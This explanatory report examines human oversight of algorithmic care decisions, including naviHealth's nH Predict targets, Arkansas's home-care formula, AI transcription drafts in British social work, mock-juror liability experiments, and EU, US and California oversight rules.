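naviHealth's case managers gather a patient's records, run nH Predict, and either ask for more days or recommend ending payment. One of the company's doctors then makes the final decision. A case manager who disagrees with the estimate therefore has to persuade a doctor, and Ross and Herman found that managers had made it costly to try.

Internal documents set a target for 2022 of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict estimated. For 2023, the target was less than 1%. It applied to each case manager's patients as a group, so if the software estimated a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays were meant to total less than 101 days.

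Suppose the software expects each of ten patients to stay 10 days, but one needs 16 because she is still on intravenous antibiotics. To keep the average at 10, the other nine can stay only 84 days in total, or about 9.3 each. A case manager who makes a justified exception for one patient therefore has a reason to be stricter with the rest.

The tightening from 3% to 1% may be smaller than it looks, because the 2023 figure included short stays, such as those of patients who soon went back to hospital, whereas the 2022 document did not mention them. Short stays lower the total, which makes the target easier to meet. They also create a perverse incentive, because a patient who deteriorates and returns to hospital after two days frees up eight days for other patients.

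Former employees said supervisors questioned them when they tried to extend stays, and suggested retraining if they did so repeatedly. A training document included a reply to use when nursing home staff thought a patient was unsafe to leave: "Why would this patient be any different?" One case manager had 27 patients, down from a recent 40, which left little time to build a case for an exception. When staff complained that a doctor kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor said the doctor might not be reading everything they wrote.

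Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for failing to meet goals that included the length-of-stay target. She had also missed deadlines for paperwork, so her dismissal does not clearly show what happened to staff who missed only that target.

Several former employees thought nH Predict was useful for understanding what a patient needed, but objected to how managers applied it. They followed estimates they believed were wrong, because departing from an estimate could count against them. These accounts therefore do not describe automation bias, and the employees' agreement with the software is no sign that they trusted it. Some of Allegheny's hotline workers also believed there was an unofficial limit on overrides, but naviHealth set a numerical limit.

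Patients could appeal to an outside contractor that reviews these disputes for Medicare. According to one former case manager, naviHealth almost always issued another denial within days of losing an appeal. The company told Ross and Herman that it issued new denials when an obstacle to discharge was gone, for example because someone had installed a ramp, or when it disagreed with the contractor. Lynch said supervisors tracked how many appeals each case manager had and told her she had too many.

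### What the evidence against naviHealth establishes

UnitedHealth says that its doctors make every decision to refuse care, using Medicare's criteria, and that nH Predict is only a guide for planning. That could be literally true even if the former employees are right. A doctor may sign every refusal while the estimate determines when the review happens and the target discourages case managers from asking for more time.

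| Claim | Basis | UnitedHealth's response |
|---|---|---|
| Case managers had a target of less than 1% in 2023 | Internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman | Says the target uses company-wide data and is one of several measures |
| Staff who missed the target risked discipline | Former employees | Says it does not judge staff on this measure alone |
| nH Predict decided when coverage ended | Allegation in a lawsuit | Denies it |
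| nH Predict has a 90% error rate | Allegation in the same lawsuit | Says the lawsuit has no merit |

In the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the Democratic majority's staff analysed documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They found that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, had refused 8.7% of requests for care after hospital in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The rise was steepest for nursing homes:

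| Insurer | Nursing-home requests refused in 2019 | Refused in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.7% |

The first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare was 2022. But Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017 and Humana's rate fell slightly, so naviHealth's involvement can't by itself explain the increase. Humana's rate then rose to 13.5% by June 2024, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office.

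The figures in the table also concern refusals to admit patients, whereas the 1% target concerned how long patients stayed. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make admission decisions. The subcommittee based its account of performance goals on press reports, mainly by Ross and Herman, so its account does not independently confirm those reports.

The subcommittee did find new evidence about another tool, a model that UnitedHealthcare tested in early 2021 to sort requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. According to the minutes of an internal committee, reviews became faster and refusals more common because reviewers found evidence against approval that they had previously missed. The tool may have made reviewers more thorough, or it may have led them to look harder for reasons to refuse. Someone independent would have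 to check a sample of the extra refusals to find out which.

### The lawsuit in late 2026

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had fractured his leg and ankle. *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* (Becker's) reports that in February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let the families pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court therefore has to decide whether the company kept that promise, and might never need to rule on how accurate nH Predict is.

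The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records, going back to November 2017, on the pay and performance reviews of the staff who recommend how much care patients get. These records could show whether the targets changed how often staff asked for extensions. The judge did not require the source code and left the question of whether the software decides coverage for later.

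The case was still some way from a verdict this autumn. In May the court reset the deadlines for deciding whether other patients can join it as a class. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, the families' lawyers argued that UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a new defence against paying back part of members' premiums. In late September, HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against insurers' practices, noted in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that Humana faces a similar suit.

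The newsletter also explains the widely repeated 90% error rate. The families allege that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For every 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower. It could also be high, because many patients are too ill to appeal.

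Reversal rates measure how often an insurer's refusals are overturned, not how accurate the software's estimates are. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to compare the estimates with how long patients actually needed to stay, including patients whose care the insurer never tried to end. A high reversal rate is still a serious warning. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites federal investigators who found that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed nursing-home refusals that naviHealth had processed.

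### Arkansas replaces nurses' judgement with a formula

Case managers at naviHealth could ask for an exception, but Arkansas left no way to ask for one when it changed how it allotted home care under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state's ARChoices scheme pays for help with daily tasks such as dressing and bathing. Until 2016, nurses visited people at home and used their own judgement to set each person's hours.

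According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*, the state had used an assessment called ArPath since 2013, but only to decide who was eligible. In January 2016 it began combining the assessment with a method called Resource Utilization Groups to set the number of hours of care. The method was a fixed classification rather than machine learning, and the same assessment always produced the same allocation.

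A formula like this has the advantage of consistency, whereas two nurses might give the same person quite different amounts of care. But it can use only what the assessment covers. Suppose two men give identical answers about washing and dressing, but one lives with a wife who can help and the other lives alone. If the formula doesn't include who else is at home, both get the same hours, while a nurse with discretion could give more to the man who lives alone.

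Federal officials had approved the scheme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an "objective tool". When the state's courts intervened in 2018, a federal official emailed the state that it "may not use nurse discretion" to allot hours. The official added that the agency would not approve a subjective method such as professional judgement, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports. The programme's terms therefore prohibited overrides in Arkansas, whereas at naviHealth they were a risk for staff.

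Kevin De Liban, a Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who challenged the system, says in KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas, including Yellville woman, continues* that about half of eligible people lost hours. In one of the lawsuits, disabled residents alleged that their own hours had fallen by an average of 43% and would no longer meet their needs. Both figures come from the system's opponents, and people who lost the most hours were probably the most likely to sue.

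Some cuts may be justified, since some nurses may have allotted more hours than people needed. But if someone loses two-fifths of their help when their disability has not changed, that is a good reason to check the formula. A nurse who knew the person could see that something was wrong but have no power to correct it.

### What the Arkansas courts decided

The courts ruled mainly on how the state had introduced the formula. In 2016, federal judge D. Price Marshall found that the department had not given people adequate notice of the change, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). In November 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in favour of the residents who had alleged the 43% cut, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

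In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled in the same dispute that the department had failed to give the public the notice that state law required. He barred it from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that he had to order it to stop again a week later. Davis, in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*, reports that he then held it in contempt of court.

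The department had asked the legislature for an emergency rule that would let it keep using the algorithm. The state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in 2019. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have gotten around Griffen's order and had not shown that it ever asked federal officials about using another method. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order* describes his dissent.

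These rulings gave people some protection but did not settle whether the formula allotted the right number of hours. A state that gave proper notice could lawfully adopt the same formula and make the same cuts. Notice still matters, because people can't point out a mistake in their assessment unless they know how it determined their hours.

Disputes over home care in Arkansas continued after the formula dispute. In 2023 the state's Department of Human Services agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a suit by three disabled people who said it had wrongly reduced or ended services, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). The department also promised changes to prevent improper cuts.

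### AI drafts in British social work

British social workers keep more control over the final text when they use AI transcription tools. The software records a conversation and turns it into a transcript, a summary or a draft for the case file, which the social worker can edit. CARE (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use such tools in social care. Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* describes research for the regulator, which found that generative AI, including tools that draft text, was the most used type of AI in social work.

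In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data, published *Scribe and Prejudice?*, a study of these tools. Its researchers interviewed 39 people at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026). Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* says that all 39 were social workers who had used AI, and that the researchers also spoke to senior staff who buy and evaluate the tools.

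Almost all the social workers said the tools brought meaningful benefits. They spent less time on administration and felt that their work-life balance and their relationships with the people they supported had improved. Better relationships are plausible, since a social worker who isn't taking notes can pay more attention to the person they're talking to.

But CARE reports that the tools also put false details and "gibberish" into people's records, and that some drafts contained false warnings that a person had thoughts of suicide. A social worker who was at the meeting should be able to spot such a mistake. If it stays in the file, a colleague reading it months later has no easy way to tell that it is false, and may treat the person quite differently because of it.

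Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that interviewees' views differed widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for overseeing them. Some of this variation may come from the tools, and some from how carefully people checked. A social worker who has never found an error may have an accurate tool, or may not have read the drafts closely. Interviews can't separate these explanations or provide an error rate.

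### Why time saved is a poor test

The councils' own evaluations focused on efficiency and paid less attention to the people receiving care, so they do not fill this gap. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Councils have an obvious reason to look at time first. According to the institute's *Transcribing trust*, Keir Starmer claimed as prime minister that AI tools could almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork.

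Time saved can be a misleading measure of AI-written assessments, because social workers who check the drafts less will usually save more time. Suppose an assessment takes 60 minutes to write without AI. One social worker skims the AI's draft for five minutes and signs it. Another spends 25 minutes comparing it with her notes and correcting it. If an evaluation measures only time, the first will appear to have done better, saving 55 minutes rather than 35, even if the signed draft contained a serious mistake.

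Some of the time spent writing may also be useful, because a social worker has to decide what mattered in the conversation and may notice that two things the person said do not fit together. Editing a fluent draft does not require this in the same way. But a social worker who no longer writes up notes late in the evening may have more energy to think about the case. The institute's interviewees valued the time they gained, but this does not show whether their assessments became more thoughtful.

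Writing for the institute, Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice* that the tools could let social workers spend much more time with people, but could have serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly. Councils have left much of this reviewing to individual social workers. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports that social workers are fully responsible for their use of the tools despite a lack of training and guidance, and that they disagree about when it is appropriate to use them.

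### How an omission changes an assessment

An AI-drafted assessment can lead to the wrong amount of care even if every statement in it is true. Suppose an 82-year-old woman tells a social worker that she washes herself. Later, she mentions that she has fallen twice getting out of the bath and now waits until her daughter is in the house before bathing. The AI's draft says, "She manages her own personal care," and leaves out the falls and the daughter. The social worker signs it because they remember the woman saying that she washes herself.

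A manager who wasn't at the visit then uses the assessment to decide how much help to fund. Nothing in it suggests that the woman needs help with bathing, so the manager approves none. If she should have had half an hour a day, she loses three and a half hours of care a week. The manager's decision is reasonable given the evidence provided, and so is a later reviewer's decision to uphold it.

An omission is harder to notice than a wrong recommendation. A false statement may clash with what the social worker remembers, but to notice an omission she has to recall the whole conversation and work out what is missing, perhaps after several other visits that day. The draft may make this harder, because an account that looks complete can shape what she remembers. The NHS mammogram readers in Taib's experiment faced a similar difficulty when the software failed to mark a cancer.

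Omissions can also make summaries unfair in ways that are hard to notice. If a model mentioned men's falls more often than women's, each summary could still seem accurate by itself. Researchers can detect this by giving the model the same notes twice, changing only the person's sex, and comparing the summaries. A social worker sees only one version, so she can't make that comparison.

### The missing experiments

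None of this evidence on adult care directly measures how much staff rely on a system's output. The naviHealth accounts come from documents, former employees and legal claims, the Arkansas evidence comes mostly from court cases, and the British study relied on interviews. These sources show that the output can shape care in several ways, but they don't show how often staff accept a wrong estimate or an incomplete draft that they were free to change.

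A controlled study of drafts would be fairly easy to design. Actors could play people who need care, so that researchers would know exactly which needs came up in each conversation. Social workers would then either write the assessment themselves or edit an AI draft in which the researchers had planted false statements and left out important facts. Two measures would distinguish the errors:

False statements corrected = false statements the social worker removes ÷ false statements in the draft

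Omissions repaired = important facts the social worker adds back ÷ important facts missing from the draft

Someone who corrected nine of ten false statements in an assessment but filled in only three of ten omissions would have made 12 useful edits and would look diligent in a log of changes. The assessment would still lack seven facts that could affect the care of the person being assessed.

The study needs a group without AI because social workers also forget things when they write their own notes. If they left out eight of the same ten facts, the AI draft would have helped despite its gaps. The researchers could then give each assessment to a manager who didn't know how it had been written, and compare the hours of care that people received.

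## Liability and legal duties: what pushes practitioners to follow or override

naviHealth's managers discouraged staff from departing from a prediction by setting a numerical target. Fear of a lawsuit can affect clinicians in much the same way, if they expect a court to judge a mistake more harshly when the software had got it right. Lawmakers, meanwhile, have written rules that protect patients only if people overrule the software when it is wrong.

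### Four combinations of advice and action

A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States or Germany must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. The usual test of a breach is what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. AI advice can change how a mistake looks afterwards, but it doesn't replace this test.

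| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The patient usually benefits, so a lawsuit is unlikely | The patient may come to harm, and the record shows that the clinician dismissed a correct warning |
| Advice is wrong | The patient may come to harm, and the clinician is still responsible but can point to the system's advice | The patient avoids the harm, so a lawsuit is unlikely and nobody may notice that the clinician was right |

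Clinicians have to decide whether to follow the software's advice without knowing whether it is right. If courts are harder on people who override right advice than on people who follow wrong advice, an unsure clinician has a legal reason to follow it. A correct override brings no legal benefit to offset this, because a patient who avoids harm has nothing to sue over.

Clinicians worry about the legal risks of both following AI recommendations and overriding them. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, a 2025 interview study, all ten physicians worried that following AI uncritically could amount to negligence. Three also worried that the software would change how they protect themselves legally, and one of them feared the consequences of recording whether they had accepted its advice. Another interview study, *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals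 on the Use of AI*, found that three of 20 health professionals worried about the legal implications of not following a recommendation, while two thought AI could help them document the reasons for a decision.

### Reading a scan once or twice

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors that Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The participants read about a patient with signs of a stroke. A radiologist reported no bleeding on the patient's brain scan, although the AI had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. The patient then received a drug that can worsen a brain bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

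*AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (AJMC, 2026) describes a study in which participants judged whether a radiologist had breached their duty. Of the 142 who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, 106 (75%) found a breach. Of the 140 who read that the radiologist had looked at it first without the AI and again after the flag, 74 (53%) did. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33.

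The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so the extra reading must have made the radiologist seem more careful. The experiment can't show whether participants cared more about the second look or about the radiologist forming a view before seeing the flag. Hospitals would need to know this, because having radiologists record a view first is cheaper than having them read every scan twice. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that double reading takes longer and that each practice must weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

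A workflow that impresses jurors may not be safer for patients. Everett's trial of physicians using GPT-4, for example, did not show that giving their own answer before seeing the model's advice helped them reject wrong advice.

### What jurors make of the AI's error rate

The same research group had already used the brain-bleed case in a larger experiment in 2025, along with a case in which a radiologist missed lung cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient or family:

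| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed (652 participants) | Lung cancer (682 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it calls normal are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Overriding a correct flag clearly counted against the radiologist in both cases. When the AI was also wrong, agreeing with it made little difference unless participants knew how rarely it missed anything. The effects of the error rates were much smaller in the cancer case and could be due to chance.

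In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and have more sympathy for radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure. Participants told that the AI was wrong about only one in 100 of the scans it called normal may instead have concluded that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see.

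The 50% figure shouldn't necessarily excuse the radiologist either. If half of all flagged scans show a real bleed, a flag is a strong reason to look very carefully before the patient gets a dangerous drug. In practice, many alerts are much less reliable, including those from Epic's sepsis model, and a jury that didn't know that could easily misjudge a doctor who dismissed one.

In neither case did the radiologist follow a false alarm, so these experiments don't compare the harm from wrongly following AI advice with the harm from wrongly rejecting the same kind of advice. Following a false alarm usually leads to more tests, which are less likely to end in court than a missed bleed. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the legal risk of disagreeing with AI discourages radiologists from overriding it, and that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary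 follow-up.

### Credit for agreeing with the AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, compared accepting and rejecting the same advice. In March 2020, they asked US adults about a doctor choosing a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed her in every version, so doctors who accepted the advice had followed wrong advice, and those who rejected it had overridden right advice.

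Each participant read one version and rated the decision from 1 to 7, where 7 meant that a reasonable doctor could certainly have made it. Tacconelli and colleagues, including all three original researchers, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany in 2023 and 2024. The analyses covered 1,356 US adults in the first study, and 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians in the second.

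| AI's advice and the dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose advised and given | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose advised, high dose given | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose advised and given | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose advised, standard dose given | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' rating in the third row. Its confidence intervals imply that this should be 6.07.)

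The lowest rating in every group went to doctors who rejected a recommendation of the standard dose. But those doctors had also given an unusually high dose, which people might consider unreasonable whatever the AI recommended. A fairer way to isolate the effect of the AI is to compare doctors who gave the same dose:

Credit for agreeing = rating when the AI advised that dose − rating when it advised the other dose

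In 2020, US adults gave doctors 1.22 points of credit for agreeing with the AI, for both the standard dose (5.77 − 4.55) and the high dose (5.09 − 3.87). In 2023, the credit fell to 0.42 points for both doses. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the later study also worded the question somewhat differently.

When the AI advised the high dose, US participants rated doctors who followed it at least as favourably as those who gave the standard dose. German physicians did the same, which matters because German courts usually rely on independent medical experts rather than juries. Neither study supports some legal scholars' earlier fear that courts' preference for standard care in malpractice cases would discourage doctors from following unusual AI recommendations.

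### What mock jurors can and cannot show

These experiments are good evidence that people judge the same mistake differently depending on the AI's advice, because the researchers changed only a few details and randomly assigned participants to the versions. Real cases could hardly show this, since few have involved medical AI and most malpractice claims settle out of court. The results may also matter in settlements, because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

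The percentages are not predictions of verdicts. Actual jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the case together, and a lawyer could explain to them why the doctor distrusted the flag. The participants also knew that the patient had been injured. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's legal risk depends on the chance of an injury as well as how people judge the decision afterwards:

Legal risk = chance of harm × chance of being held liable if harm occurs

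Suppose juries would find against 50% of doctors who harmed a patient by following wrong advice and 70% of those who did so by overriding right advice. If following the advice would harm ten patients in 100 and overriding it would harm four, the doctor's legal risk is 5% if she follows it and 2.8% if she overrides it, so the legally safer choice is also better for her patients. But if overriding would harm eight patients in 100, the legal risk of overriding rises to 5.6%, and following the advice becomes legally safer even though it harms more people. Legal safety and patients' interests therefore conflict mainly when the two choices would harm similar numbers of patients, which is also when doctors are least sure that they are right.

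Nobody in these experiments was treating a patient, so the results don't show how much fear of liability changes clinical decisions. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on physicians' views of AI, found only three studies that explored malpractice and four that explored liability. It also found that most physicians say they would rely on their own or a colleague's judgement if they disagreed with the AI. They may behave differently when the disagreement is recorded.

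### Rules that require a capable human check

Malpractice law applies to a decision after someone has been harmed. Other rules set conditions in advance on the people who use the software or on the decisions they make with it.

| Rule | Where it applies | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it |
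| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, since 2018 | Consider the case and change the decision |
| US test for clinical decision support | Software that advises health professionals | Review the basis of a recommendation without relying mainly on the recommendation |
| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers' decisions about medical necessity, since January 2025 | Judge the individual patient's needs with suitable clinical expertise |

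### The EU AI Act and automation bias

The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* mentions automation bias by name. The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much. Overseers must also be free to disregard its output in any particular case.

Awareness is a weak safeguard against automation bias. Planted errors misled the physicians in Qazi's first trial despite their training in AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. A supplier can add a warning to the screen but can't stop a hospital from giving a nurse 40 alerts an hour. Article 26 does require organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and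 to support them.

These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stand-alone group includes some systems that control access to essential public services, so it could cover software that decides who gets home care.

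The rules for medical devices may become weaker before then. An amendment to the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the EU to limit requirements such as Article 14 where product law already gives equal or better protection. Germany's TÜV association, whose members test and certify products, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026) that a separate reform could take medical devices out of the Act. Its members have a commercial interest in more testing, but these possible changes still mean that hospitals can't yet be sure which rules they will have to follow.

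### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. European data-protection authorities say that the human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token check is not enough.

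An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a loan.

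The same reasoning could apply to a European hospital or social-services department that buys risk scores from a company. But the court set no numerical test for when a decision draws strongly on a score. A high rate of agreement between staff decisions and scores would be poor evidence of this. Better evidence would be how often staff changed their minds after seeing the score, and whether managers allowed them to depart from it.

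### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images, such as mammograms and X-rays, doesn't qualify, however clearly its recommendations are explained.

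The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It had previously expected exempt software to offer several options, but now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. The clinician must still be able to review the reasons for the recommendation. A single recommendation saves doctors from reading through bad alternatives, but it also gives them less to compare with their own view.

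Clinicians who can review the basis for advice may still misjudge it. The dermatologists in Chanda's study, for example, often accepted a wrong answer when its sources seemed to support it. Checking also takes time, which a doctor may not have when a patient could be developing sepsis.

### Insurers' decisions in California

California's SB 1120 applies to insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software may not base its assessment only on data about a group of patients.

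Under California's SB 1120, the reviewer must consider the particular patient, not just sign the decision. But that review may be brief if the software has already given reasons for refusal and the reviewer has dozens more cases to finish. The allegations about nH Predict concern this kind of pressure, although SB 1120 would probably not apply to those cases because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans.

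### Whether oversight puts blame on the wrong person

Ben Green argues that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. In his view, the requirement makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes. When that person misses one, the agency and the supplier can blame the person instead of answering for the tool.

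Madeleine Elish, who also studied the nurses at Duke, described this problem in 2019 as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure, even if the operator had little control over the technology.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with 199 US participants, offers some support. Participants divided the fault for an injury between the victim, the organisation that deployed an AI system, the person who used it and the AI itself. A third assigned some fault to the AI. When the researchers then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, they moved much of that fault to the victim and the user, although they could have assigned it all to the organisation. The radiology experiments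 can't test this, because their participants judged only whether the radiologist had breached a duty.

The main reply to Green is that reviewers do correct some errors when they have enough information and the authority to disagree. Allegheny County's hotline workers did this when a fault made the risk scores too low. Green's evidence is therefore a better argument against relying on untested oversight than against having any oversight.

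But reviewers who catch some errors are not necessarily to blame for missing the rest. In the *Nature Health* experiment, the researchers told participants that radiologists must use the skill "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances". Taib's experienced readers typically missed most of the cancers that the software missed, so a radiologist who misses one may be doing as well as most of her colleagues would. If anyone was careless, it may have been the hospital, for introducing the software without checking how it affected readers.

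Green proposes that agencies should have to produce evidence that people can oversee a tool before adopting it. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but doesn't specify how often they must catch an error. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how regulators might check compliance, including by testing how well oversight works in practice. A hospital could run such a test by giving its staff past cases with known outcomes and some wrong advice, under normal time pressure. If most of them missed the same errors, the hospital would have to change the software or the workflow, because telling staff to be more careful would mainly determine who gets blamed.
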